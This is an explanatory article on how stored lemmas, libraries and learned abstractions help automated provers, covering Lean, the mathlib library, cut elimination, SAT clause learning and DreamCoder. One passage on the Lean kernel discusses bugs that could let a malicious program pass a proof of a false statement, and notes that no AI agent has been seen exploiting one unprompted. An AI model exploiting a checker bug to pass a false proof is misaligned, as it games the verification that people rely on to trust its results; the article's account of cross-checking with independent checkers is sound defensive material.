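# Lemma libraries and learned abstractions in automated reasoning

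## Lemmas, libraries and proof checkers

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that find or check proofs. Many of these programs store what they have proved. A lemma is a stored statement that has been proved, so later proofs can cite it instead of proving it again. A library is a stored collection of definitions, lemmas or program functions that later work can use. Mathematicians have always reused results in this way. For example, they use Pythagoras's theorem without proving it each time.

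Between 2024 and 2026, provers (AI systems that search for formal proofs) went from failing at almost every university competition problem to solving whole collections of them. Researchers disagree about how much libraries contributed to this and what kind of library matters. Part of the disagreement concerns abstraction. An abstraction is a general definition, lemma or function that replaces several special cases, and a good one saves work on problems that nobody has met yet. Machines may have to find their own abstractions before they can go beyond what people know, or the ones people have already written down may be enough.

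### A proof that a machine can check

A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a program to check every step. Many provers write theirs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, as the Simons Foundation recounts in *From Trust to Verification*. The following Lean code defines even numbers, proves a fact about them, and uses that fact in another proof.

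```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_sum (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩

theorem even_sum_three (m n p : Nat)
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) (hp : IsEven p) :
    IsEven (m + n + p) := by
  apply even_sum
  · exact even_sum m n hm hn
  · exact hp
```

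The line that starts with `def` defines the property `IsEven`, which holds for n when n = 2k for some natural number k. The word `theorem` introduces a statement and its proof. Lean has no logical distinction between theorems and lemmas, and `even_sum` counts as a lemma here only because the next proof cites it.

Everything after `by` is the proof. Lean keeps track of the goal, the statement that still needs a proof, and the facts available for proving it. A proof step, or tactic, is a command that changes or closes the goal. In `even_sum`, the first goal is to prove that m + n is even. The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions that m and n are even, giving numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. The `exact` line then gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and leaves the remaining arithmetic to `omega`, a tactic that settles linear equations and inequalities in whole numbers.

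In `even_sum_three`, the tactic `apply even_sum` cites the lemma. It replaces the goal that (m + n) + p is even with two smaller goals, that m + n is even and that p is even. Citing the lemma again closes the first goal, and the assumption `hp` closes the second. Doubling never appears in the proof. The saving is tiny here, but the citation would look the same if the lemma had taken a hundred pages to prove.

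Definitions save space in a similar way. An online library of arithmetic has an entry, *PA006H*, for the same fact about two even numbers, and readers can switch between its short and long forms. The long form replaces "even" with its definition: for all m and n, if m = 2a for some a and n = 2b for some b, then m + n = 2c for some c. Software expands the short form into the long one before passing it to the checker, so the definition helps whoever reads or searches for a proof but adds nothing to what the checker accepts.

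### What the kernel guarantees

In Lean, each tactic is a program that builds part of a proof term, the fully explicit version of the proof. A small separate program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the finished term, so the tactics don't have to be trusted. Lecture notes from MIT classify everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". This suits AI very well, because a prover's wrong guesses use computing time but never produce a false theorem. It also makes lemmas safe to share, because someone who cites `even_sum` need not read its proof or know whether a person or a machine wrote it.

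The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, describe a bug that could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in such discoveries in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding bugs. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without explicit instructions. The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. The Lean community now has 36 such checkers. Breitner's own, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Rechecking is also fast. In the Lean kernel arena's *mathlib* test, the fastest checker checks all of Lean's main library,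 112 million lines in exported form, in 63 seconds.

The kernel checks that a proof proves its statement. A harder problem is that it cannot check whether the statement is the one its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference warns in *Validating a Lean Proof*. If the definition of `IsEven` had let k be any fraction, every number would count as even, `even_sum` would still be provable, and the kernel would accept the proof.

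The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a misstated theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. A natural attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still compiles it. Nobody could prove this false statement, but a misstatement that was true and easy to prove would be harder to notice. The Lean code may also prove less than its readers suppose. Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026 and found around 38 cases where the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

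A library also supplies definitions that experts have already read, a role that has little to do with finding proofs. In July 2026 Buzzard received, through a colleague, an AI system's counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck, in a Lean file of 1,076 lines. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, also on Xena, reports that he confirmed the result in under five minutes because the statement used only concepts from the standard library. By contrast, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof, because the library lacks several of the definitions.

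The Riemann hypothesis was one of the easier cases. Its statement was already in Mathlib, and number theorists had vetted it, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in November 2026. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers compared the proof's statement with Mathlib's by machine, ran several checkers on the proof, and certified it within about a day.

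The kernel also doesn't measure how interesting a statement is. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. A program could keep adding such statements to a library forever, so a library needs some other way to select what goes in.

### Mathlib

Lean's main library is mathlib, a shared collection that volunteers began in 2017 and people still curate by hand. By the summer of 2026 it held 2.3 million lines of code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate school mathematics and selected research topics. In August, Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. An earlier talk by Rothgang, *Growing mathlib*,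 gave 230,000 theorems, 116,000 definitions and 650 contributors.

Anyone may propose or review an addition to mathlib, but only 28 maintainers can accept it. Another 32 experienced reviewers can recommend acceptance. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*, maintainers usually have research-level knowledge of some field, serve renewable two-year terms and are responsible for keeping the design coherent. They push contributors towards generality. For instance, mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because a vector space is a special case of a module and lemmas about modules already apply to it. Rothgang also explains that mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics might prove useful in combination with any other, which requires the parts to be compatible.

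Mathlib no longer stands out for its size alone. An OpenAI model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks while formalizing a single counterexample, and Anthropic's Claude wrote 13 million in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. It is unclear whether anyone will build on such code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". At least two of them maintain mathlib and so are hardly neutral, but they argue specifically that, because the theorem was not seriously in doubt, the formal version is valuable only for what others can do with it.

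The entries of mathlib form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each entry to every entry it uses. In the example above, arrows lead from `even_sum_three` to `even_sum` and `IsEven`. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted the graph as it stood on 2 February 2026. It had 308,129 entries and 8.4 million arrows, or about 27 per entry. A later dataset, *TheoremGraph* (2026), combines snapshots of several versions and has 351,397 entries and 9.3 million arrows. These totals do not match Rothgang's, probably because automatically generated entries were counted differently.

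Li and colleagues found that Lean inserts 74.2% of the arrows on its own, for instance to record what the plus sign means in a given formula. The second most cited entry in mathlib, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem is not in the top hundred. Citation counts are therefore a poor guide to a lemma's mathematical worth. About half of the arrows (50.9%) join entries from different branches of mathlib's naming scheme. This gives some support to keeping mathlib as a single library, although many of those arrows must lead to general machinery rather than to another field of mathematics.

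In the same study, the median file uses only 1.6% of the material it imports. A prover with access to all of mathlib likewise needs only a few entries for any one goal. It has to find them, a task called premise selection.

### Four places to keep a result

A shared library such as mathlib is one of the places where a prover can keep a result. Adding a result is slow, but each accepted one has passed both kernel checking and human review, and anyone can cite it for years afterwards.

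A prover can also keep a pool of lemmas for the problem it is working on. AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, eight of them by the end of the contest. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system's proofs of the first three problems used 23, 26 and 78 theorems. Pools can become very large. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a system that posted each theorem statement as a "card" in a shared dependency graph and attached a proof once it had accepted one. The finished proof contained 29,511 theorems. The kernel checks the lemmas in a pool just as it checks mathlib, but nobody has selected them for use elsewhere, and they may never be used on a second problem unless someone moves them into a library.

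A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also store knowledge of lemmas and proofs. A prover's base model, the language model it was built on, may have been trained on all of mathlib and many textbooks, and can then write the name of a lemma or the idea of a proof without looking anything up. Nobody can list what the weights hold, and the kernel cannot check them. They also go out of date. They don't include a lemma proved last week, and if mathlib has renamed a lemma since training, the model writes the old name, which fails to compile.

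The last place is the model's context, which can include lemmas that a search tool has fetched from a library, or less formal material. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, AI agents kept a file of useful argument patterns and pitfalls, and updated it as they worked. A proof cannot cite an argument pattern as it would a lemma, but the pattern can still make the next proof easier to find.

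If researchers remove access to mathlib and the prover's score hardly falls, the prover may not need stored lemmas, or it may have them in its weights and prove them again when needed. Removing only the library cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The usual test sets

Researchers in this field often use four collections of problems. MiniF2F has 488 formally stated problems, mostly from school mathematics and olympiads. PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced it in July 2024, the methods tested had solved 1 of its 640 problems in Lean. Logical Intelligence, the developer of the prover Aleph, reports in *Aleph prover* that by 25 August 2026 Aleph had solved all 672 problems in the enlarged set, with about 18 lemmas per proof and at an average cost of about $74. CombiBench has 100 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of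 counting and arrangement. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred unpublished problems that range up to research level. Its problems require an answer that a program can verify, such as a number, instead of a formal proof. Scores on all four collections are counts of solved problems and don't show whether a lemma from one problem helped with another.

### Three views

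Some hold that AI systems must discover their own abstractions through library learning, which automatically builds a library from a system's earlier solutions. They argue that concepts people have already written down will not take a machine far into new mathematics. Others hold that a large shared library accounts for most of a prover's success, if the prover can search it well. A third view is that a strong base model invents the lemmas it needs while working on a problem, so a stored library saves it effort but does not determine what it can prove.

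## How a stored lemma brings new conclusions within reach

Supporters of all three views agree that storing a proved lemma never changes what follows from the axioms, because anyone can replace a citation of the lemma with its proof. With an unlimited budget, a prover would reach the same theorems with or without a library. But real provers have to stop after some number of steps or dollars, and a stored lemma can let them reach a theorem they would otherwise not prove within that limit.

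Unlike a new lemma, a new axiom can make more theorems provable, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that it can also drastically shorten the proofs of some theorems that were already provable. Take Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols" (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). A shorter proof would contradict the sentence it proved, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists and the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence, for instance by checking every shorter string of symbols in turn, but only at enormous length. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this argument becomes a short proof. Lemmas could not shorten the proof in this way, because the symbols in their own proofs count too. Mathlib grows by definitions and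 lemmas, so everything in it already followed from Lean's axioms.

### Shorter proofs and shorter searches

A lemma can make a proof shorter. The following Lean code shows the start of a sequence of lemmas, each using the previous one twice.

```lean
theorem up2 (P : Nat → Prop) (h : ∀ x, P x → P (x + 1))
    (x : Nat) (hx : P x) : P (x + 2) := by
  exact h (x + 1) (h x hx)

theorem up4 (P : Nat → Prop) (h : ∀ x, P x → P (x + 1))
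    (x : Nat) (hx : P x) : P (x + 4) := by
  exact up2 P h (x + 2) (up2 P h x hx)
```

Here `P` is any property of numbers, and the assumption `h` says that whenever x has the property, so does x + 1. The lemma `up2` applies `h` twice to get from x to x + 2, and `up4` applies `up2` twice to get to x + 4. Continuing this way, the 40th lemma gets from x to x + 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹² steps, and each lemma has a one-line proof. If we replace every cited lemma with its proof, the last proof applies `h` about 10¹² times. Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, study the same construction in pure logic and note that every proof without lemmas must contain all of those applications. In Lean, induction on the natural numbers can replace all 40 lemmas with a few lines.

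A lemma can also shorten the search for a proof, even if it doesn't shorten the proof itself, by splitting one deep search into two shallower ones. Suppose a prover has 10 possible moves at each step and the theorem needs 12 steps. A blind search covers up to 10¹² sequences of moves. Now suppose a lemma with a 6-step proof can replace 6 of the 12 steps. Finding the lemma's proof takes a search of at most 10⁶ sequences. The main proof then needs 7 steps, including one that cites the lemma. Because the citation is an eleventh possible move, this search covers up to 11⁷ sequences, or about 2 × 10⁷. Together, the two searches are about 49,000 times smaller than the original, even though the prover uses the lemma only once and the complete proof is one step longer (13 instead of 12).

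This assumes that the prover knows which lemma to prove. If it has to try candidates one at a time, at about 2 × 10⁷ sequences each, it matches the number of sequences in a blind search at around 49,000 candidates. If it needs 100,000, finding the lemma takes twice as many sequences as the lemma saves on that problem. But the prover only has to find the lemma once. Each later problem that can use it takes 2 × 10⁷ sequences instead of 10¹², so by the third problem the prover has tried fewer sequences in total than blind search would have, provided that the library doesn't also fill up with useless lemmas that add moves to every step.

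How much a lemma shrinks the search also depends on how many moves the prover considers at each step. A strong model might narrow the choice to two plausible moves. The search for the 12-step proof then covers 4,096 sequences without the lemma and 2,251 with it, a reduction that hardly justifies storing the lemma. But for a 60-step proof, a lemma that replaced 30 steps would still make the search about 1,900 times smaller. A better model therefore needs fewer lemmas for the same theorem, but it may need them again for harder theorems.

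### What happens when lemmas are removed

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. The cut rule takes a proof of A and a proof of C that assumes A, and combines them into a proof of C that no longer assumes A. Aryal (2026) explains in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that Lean's `have` tactic makes a cut inside a proof. The tactic proves an intermediate claim and names it so that later lines can use it.

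In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that cuts are unnecessary in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" applied to objects. A mechanical procedure, cut elimination, turns any proof with cuts into one without them. As Carbone and Semmes explain in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, the procedure pushes each cut back towards the axioms and replaces cuts on complicated statements with cuts on their simpler parts, until none remain. When a proof uses a lemma twice, the procedure copies the lemma's proof. The copies may contain further lemmas, whose proofs must also be copied, and this is the main reason proofs grow. In return, every formula in the finished proof is a part of the theorem or a special case of a part. In arithmetic with induction, the procedure may turn a finite proof into an infinite one.

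Richard Statman in 1979 and V. P. Orevkov in 1982 showed that some theorems have proofs of length n with cuts, but their proofs without cuts grow in length like the sequence 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, in which each number is 2 to the power of the one before. The next number has 19,729 digits. Moser and Zach stress in *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* that these theorems have no short proofs without cuts, so no elimination procedure could avoid the growth.

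George Boolos found an example small enough to write out in full, and published it in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". In ordinary arithmetical notation, it has five assumptions:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- D(1)
- if D(x), then D(x + 1)

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where f grows extremely fast: f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). The value of f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The obvious proof starts at D(1) and applies the last assumption repeatedly until it reaches D(f(5, 5)), which takes more steps than there are atoms in the universe. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) recounts Boolos's result that every cut-free proof in first-order logic has a length of this order.

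Boolos's short proof uses second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of objects. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. A number is reachable if it belongs to every inductive set, and row x is good if f(x, y) is reachable whenever y is. It is easy to show that row 1 is good. The third assumption then gives the key lemma: if row x is good, so is row x + 1. Applying the lemma four times shows that row 5 is good. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

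Both lemmas and a richer language help this proof, since the definition of "reachable" quantifies over all inductive sets. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) rightly makes separate claims about the length of cut-free proofs and about what second-order logic can express. The example is therefore at least as much evidence for the value of good definitions as for the value of stored lemmas.

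### Why general lemmas save the most

Storing a lemma that states a single fact saves only exact repeats of its proof. A general lemma, which begins with "for all", can have uses that look different from one another. In the ladder above, `up4` uses `up2` at x for the first half of the climb to x + 4, and at x + 2 for the second half. The expanded proof never repeats a step exactly, because each application of `h` concerns a new number.

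The form of the general statement matters too. According to Hetzl and colleagues, lemmas that use only "for all x" can shorten proofs exponentially, but greater savings require lemmas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", or contain such an alternation implicitly in an "if". Robert Solovay's example, which Carbone and Semmes work through, shows how powerful nesting can be. In it, 0 is feasible, and so is any number obtained by adding 1 to a feasible number or by adding or multiplying two feasible numbers. There is no rule for powers. The task is to prove that a tower of n + 1 twos is feasible.

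Multiplying alone takes too many steps, since even repeated squaring needs a number of steps that is itself a tower of about n − 1 twos. Solovay's proof instead defines levels of numbers. A number is at level 0 if it is feasible, and at level 1 if raising any feasible number to that power gives a feasible number. In general, x is at level i if, for every z at level i − 1, the power zˣ is also at level i − 1. The product of two numbers at a level is also at that level, and z² is just z times z, so 2 is at every level. The proof starts with 2 at level n. Since 2 is also at level n − 1, the definition puts 2² at level n − 1. Since 2 is at level n − 2 as well, 2 to the power 2² is at level n − 2. Each step down adds another 2 to the tower, and at level 0 the whole tower is feasible. The number of lines in the proof grows only in proportion to n.

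The proof is short in large part because the definitions give each level a name. Each level's definition mentions the previous level twice, so its fully expanded form is more than twice as long as the previous level's. Without the names, the proof would still have few lines, but they would soon be too long to write.

Lemmas can greatly shorten proofs even in propositional logic, which has no "for all". The pigeonhole principle says that if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box gets at least two balls. Carbone and Semmes report that its propositional version has proofs of size polynomial in n when cuts, the steps that use lemmas, are allowed, but that every proof without cuts is exponentially long.

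### Learned clauses in SAT solvers

SAT solvers use stored lemmas automatically. A SAT solver decides whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, which are "or" statements such as "a or not b". A simple solver guesses a value for one variable after another and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value. If every branch fails, the formula has no solution, and the record of the failed search amounts to a proof in tree-like resolution.

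Resolution has a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". In a tree-like proof, each derived clause supports only one later step, so using it again requires deriving it again.

In clause learning, the solver identifies which guesses caused a contradiction and stores a new clause that rules out that combination. For example, suppose the solver sets a to true, guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then sets c to true, and a and c together lead to a contradiction. Without clause learning, it might reach this contradiction again for every setting of the 20 variables, about a million times. Storing the clause "not a or not c" after the first contradiction prevents this repetition. The clause is a lemma because it follows from the formula and later steps can use it.

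*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, 2011) compares clause-learning solvers with general resolution, where a proof can reuse any derived clause. With a slight change to the standard method and unlimited restarts, which drop the solver's guesses but keep its learned clauses, clause learning can efficiently simulate general resolution, whose proofs can be exponentially shorter than tree-like ones. Conversely, resolution can simulate any run of clause learning with a proof at most n times as long, where n is the number of variables.

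The simulation does not guarantee that a solver will find the short proof. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley point out in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) that such results assume an ideal strategy for deciding which variable to guess next. They drop that assumption and get a weaker result that covers only resolution proofs whose clauses all stay below a fixed length.

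Learned clauses are also a narrow kind of lemma. They can mention only the variables of the original formula, so the solver can't define a new notion such as "the number of balls in the first k boxes". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even general resolution needs exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle. On such problems, improving how a solver stores clauses does not help unless it also gets new concepts to state them in.

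### How far mathlib compresses

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured how much a real library shortens mathematics. They argue that the mathematics people discover and value is the part of formal mathematics that compresses well. They model a piece of mathematics as a string of primitive symbols, and a definition or lemma as a macro, a single symbol that stands for a longer string. A string's wrapped length is the number of symbols it has when macros are allowed, and its unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols it has after every macro is expanded.

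The paper compares two kinds of monoid, a mathematical structure in which joining two strings gives another string. In the free abelian monoid, the order of the symbols doesn't matter. With only one primitive symbol, a string is just a number, and macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on work like decimal notation. Every number up to 999 needs at most 27 symbols, and every number up to 999,999 at most 54, so doubling the number of symbols allowed squares the range. Macros shorten some strings more than others. If they stand for powers of three instead, 27 copies of a symbol need one macro, but 25 copies need five symbols (9 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 1).

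In the free monoid, order matters, so there are far more strings to cover. Two letters form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and no short list of macros can shorten most of them. The paper defines f(s) as the largest r such that every string of at most r primitive symbols can be written with at most s symbols once macros are allowed. For the decimal macros, f(s) lies between 10^(s/9 − 1) and 10^(s/9 + 1). In the free monoid, if the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially, f(s) is less than a constant times s, and exceeding this linear bound takes exponentially many macros.

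Aksenov and colleagues then examined the October 2025 version of mathlib, which had about 464,000 entries. They measured an entry's wrapped length by counting the tokens in its source code, and its unwrapped length by expanding every reference, layer by layer, down to the basic elements of Lean. The depth of an entry is the largest number of layers below it. The median wrapped length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 tokens at all depths, but each extra layer roughly doubled the median unwrapped length, as in the ladder of `up2` and `up4`. The deepest entries have about 300 layers, and the longest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms.

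The pattern fits the free abelian monoid with sparse macros but not the free monoid. The authors infer that human mathematics is a thin, polynomially growing part of an exponentially growing whole. Their measurements show convincingly that mathlib is deep and that its entries stay short, but they are weaker evidence for this broader claim. Any library whose entries each cite the layer below about twice would produce similar curves, even one made by a program that kept adding pointless layers. The study has no sample of worthless formal mathematics for comparison.

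The authors give a theoretical reason to think that much of formal mathematics is hard to compress. For a typical large formula with no solution, they expect the shortest proof that it has none to be exponentially long, and they say that radically shorter proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. But Carbone and Semmes explain that short proofs for all such statements exist, in some proof system, exactly if NP = coNP. As far as anyone knows, that could be true even if P ≠ NP. The authors therefore need to assume a stronger conjecture, one about typical cases instead of the worst case.

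The model also simplifies mathlib a good deal, because it records how often an entry uses each other entry but ignores their order and how they fit together. The authors reply that the two monoids differ mainly in how fast they grow, and that some monoids in which order matters behave like the abelian one. They also have not identified which entries of mathlib act as the macros. Their analysis treats every non-primitive entry as a macro, including a 7-token abbreviation that unwraps to 10⁴⁸ terms. They call finding the right set of macros a deep open problem.

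An unwrapped length of 10¹⁰⁴ is the size of one particular proof after expansion. A different proof might be much shorter, so the library may have saved far fewer than 10¹⁰⁴ steps of work. Aryal found far smaller savings inside individual proofs. He compared mathlib with two human research projects and a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. For each proof of at least 10 steps, he calculated its size with and without its intermediate claims. He also looked for repeated pieces that the author could have proved once and reused, and measured how much of that possible saving the author achieved.

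| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Claims used exactly once | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Proofs that are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of possible saving achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs without automated tactics | 86% | 82% | 55% |

Reusing repeated pieces could halve the size of only about 2% of mathlib's proofs, so real proofs are far from Boolos's example. Expanding all of a project's own lemmas makes the median project about twice as large in mathlib and nearly three times as large in OpenAI's library. These modest factors are compatible with the figure of 10¹⁰⁴, because doubling at each of 300 layers produces an enormous increase. Aryal's method recognises only identical pieces, so it misses the general lemmas that can save the most.

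OpenAI's model evidently proved its theorems without writing compact proofs. Some of the gap with mathlib exists because of its heavier use of automated tactics and because reviewers polish mathlib's proofs, but a gap remains even against the human research projects. Many of the model's claims lengthen the finished proof, but they may still have been useful, since a claim used only once can split a long search in two, as in the 12-step example. Finished proofs don't record the search, so these data don't show how often that happened.

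### Finding the short proof

Traditional provers search mostly without lemmas, even though lemmas can make proofs much shorter. Hetzl and colleagues explain that a cut-free search is much smaller, because the prover has to consider only formulas built from parts of the theorem. With cuts, it could insert any of infinitely many statements at any point. Their program takes a finished cut-free proof, looks for regularities in it, and constructs general lemmas that shorten it, exponentially in the best cases. Because the program needs the long proof first, the lemmas can help only with later problems. Finding the best definitions for a whole library is harder still, and Aksenov and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could do it quickly enough to guide its exploration.

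In experiments on Boolos's inference, provers could find the necessary lemmas but not the concept that made them easy to state. In 2022 no higher-order prover (a program that can reason about sets and properties as well as objects) could prove the inference without help. Benzmüller and colleagues then wrote two definitions by hand, one for inductive sets and one for the statement that f(x, y) is reachable. With these, several provers found a short proof, and the prover E discovered the necessary lemmas by itself, including the step from one row to the next. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, E needed only a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* still describes the built-in methods for guessing such concepts as far too weak in general.

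These provers do not use language models. A language model would have an advantage on this problem because inductive sets appear in many textbooks, but it would not have that advantage with a definition nobody has written down yet.

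## The case for abstractions that a system discovers itself

In the experiments on Boolos's inference, the prover E found the necessary lemmas only after people had written the definitions. Supporters of library learning want the program to write the definitions as well. They argue that any fixed vocabulary limits what a search can find, because a solution that is short in the right terms may be too long to find in the terms available. In their view, becoming an expert in a subject largely means building a better language for it, so a system should extend its language as it solves problems.

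Researchers developed this view mainly in program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a set of examples. Given the example that "Alan Turing" should become "A.T.", a synthesizer should find a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". It builds programs from primitives, the functions it has at the start, and choosing them takes skill. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) explains that leaving out a key primitive can make complex tasks unsolvable, while adding unnecessary ones can make the search too large to finish.

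DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known system that learns its own library. One of its tasks was to sort a list of numbers. It first learned a function that keeps the elements that pass a given test. It used this function to define the largest element of a list, and used that to define the nth largest. It could then sort a list by collecting the nth largest element for each n in turn. This program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis, Wong and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. A shorter sorting program may exist in those primitives, but DreamCoder had not found one before it built up its library.

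### How DreamCoder works

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it tries to solve a batch of tasks with its current library. A neural network called the recognition model uses the examples for a task to estimate which functions the solution is likely to use. DreamCoder then runs programs on the examples, from the most probable to the least, and keeps up to five that work.

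In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for parts that its solutions have in common, which are often hidden, and turns them into new functions. Suppose one recursive program doubles every element of a list and another subtracts one from every element. DreamCoder rewrites both in equivalent forms until a shared pattern appears, in which some function is applied to each element. It adds this pattern, which programmers know as `map`, to the library. Even these two small programs have about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings between them, but DreamCoder represents them all in minutes with a data structure of about a million nodes that stores shared parts only once.

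The dreaming phase trains the recognition model. DreamCoder usually has only 100 to 200 training tasks, too few for a large neural network, so it generates more. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new problems, solves those problems, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from these "dreams" and half from tasks in the wake phase. In a drawing domain, the first dreams were mostly simple line segments. After 20 cycles, they combined learned shapes in ways that appeared nowhere in the training tasks.

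### The description-length objective

The abstraction phase chooses the library L that minimises a total description length:

cost(L) + cost(ρ₁ given L) + cost(ρ₂ given L) + … + cost(ρₙ given L)

Here ρ₁ is the shortest known solution to the first task written with that library, and so on. The first term stops the library from growing without limit. Without it, DreamCoder could store every solution whole and write each program as a single call.

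Each description length is the negative logarithm of a probability. In *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), every function in the library has a probability, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its functions. If all b functions are equally likely, a program with d calls has probability 1/bᵈ and a description length of d × log₂ b bits. The library's description length is proportional to the total size of its definitions.

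The same quantity measures how hard the program is to find. A synthesizer that tries programs from most to least probable will have covered every program of probability p after at most 1/p attempts, which here is bᵈ. Ellis and colleagues call d the depth of the search and b its breadth. Like a stored lemma, a learned function reduces depth but increases breadth, because it adds an option at every step.

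Adding functions to a library often makes the search much smaller because it shortens the solutions. With 10 functions, a 32-call solution lies in a space of 10³² programs. If 20 more functions reduce the solution to 5 calls, the space shrinks to 30⁵, or about 24 million. But if the same 20 functions only shorten a solution from 8 calls to 7, the space grows about 200-fold, from 10⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁰. The recognition model offsets some of this growth by giving most functions a low probability on any particular task.

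### When a name pays for itself

The following three programs work on a list `xs`. Because `sort` puts the smallest element first, `take 3 (reverse (sort xs))` gives the three largest elements.

```
sum (take 3 (reverse (sort xs)))             6 symbols
map double (take 3 (reverse (sort xs)))      7 symbols
take 3 (reverse (sort (filter even xs)))     7 symbols
```

The programs have 20 symbols in total if we count each name or number as one symbol and ignore brackets. Suppose the library gains a function for the shared fragment.

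```
top3 ys = take 3 (reverse (sort ys))         7 symbols

sum (top3 xs)                                3 symbols
map double (top3 xs)                         4 symbols
top3 (filter even xs)                        4 symbols
```

The total falls to 18. Each use replaces four symbols with one, and the definition adds seven, so n uses save 3n − 7 symbols. With only the first two programs, naming the fragment would have raised the total from 13 to 14. A smaller fragment, such as `reverse (sort ys)`, has to be used more often. Naming it saves one symbol per use and its definition adds five, so it takes six uses to shorten the total.

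A more general function can look worse by this measure. Suppose the library instead gains `top n ys`, which gives the n largest elements for any n. Its definition takes eight symbols and each use saves only two, so the total for the three programs rises to 22. But it would help with a later task about the five largest elements, which `top3` would not. Wong and colleagues point out the same problem in drawing. After solving tasks with polygons whose sides all have length 3, a compressing system may choose a function for polygons of that size over one that accepts any size.

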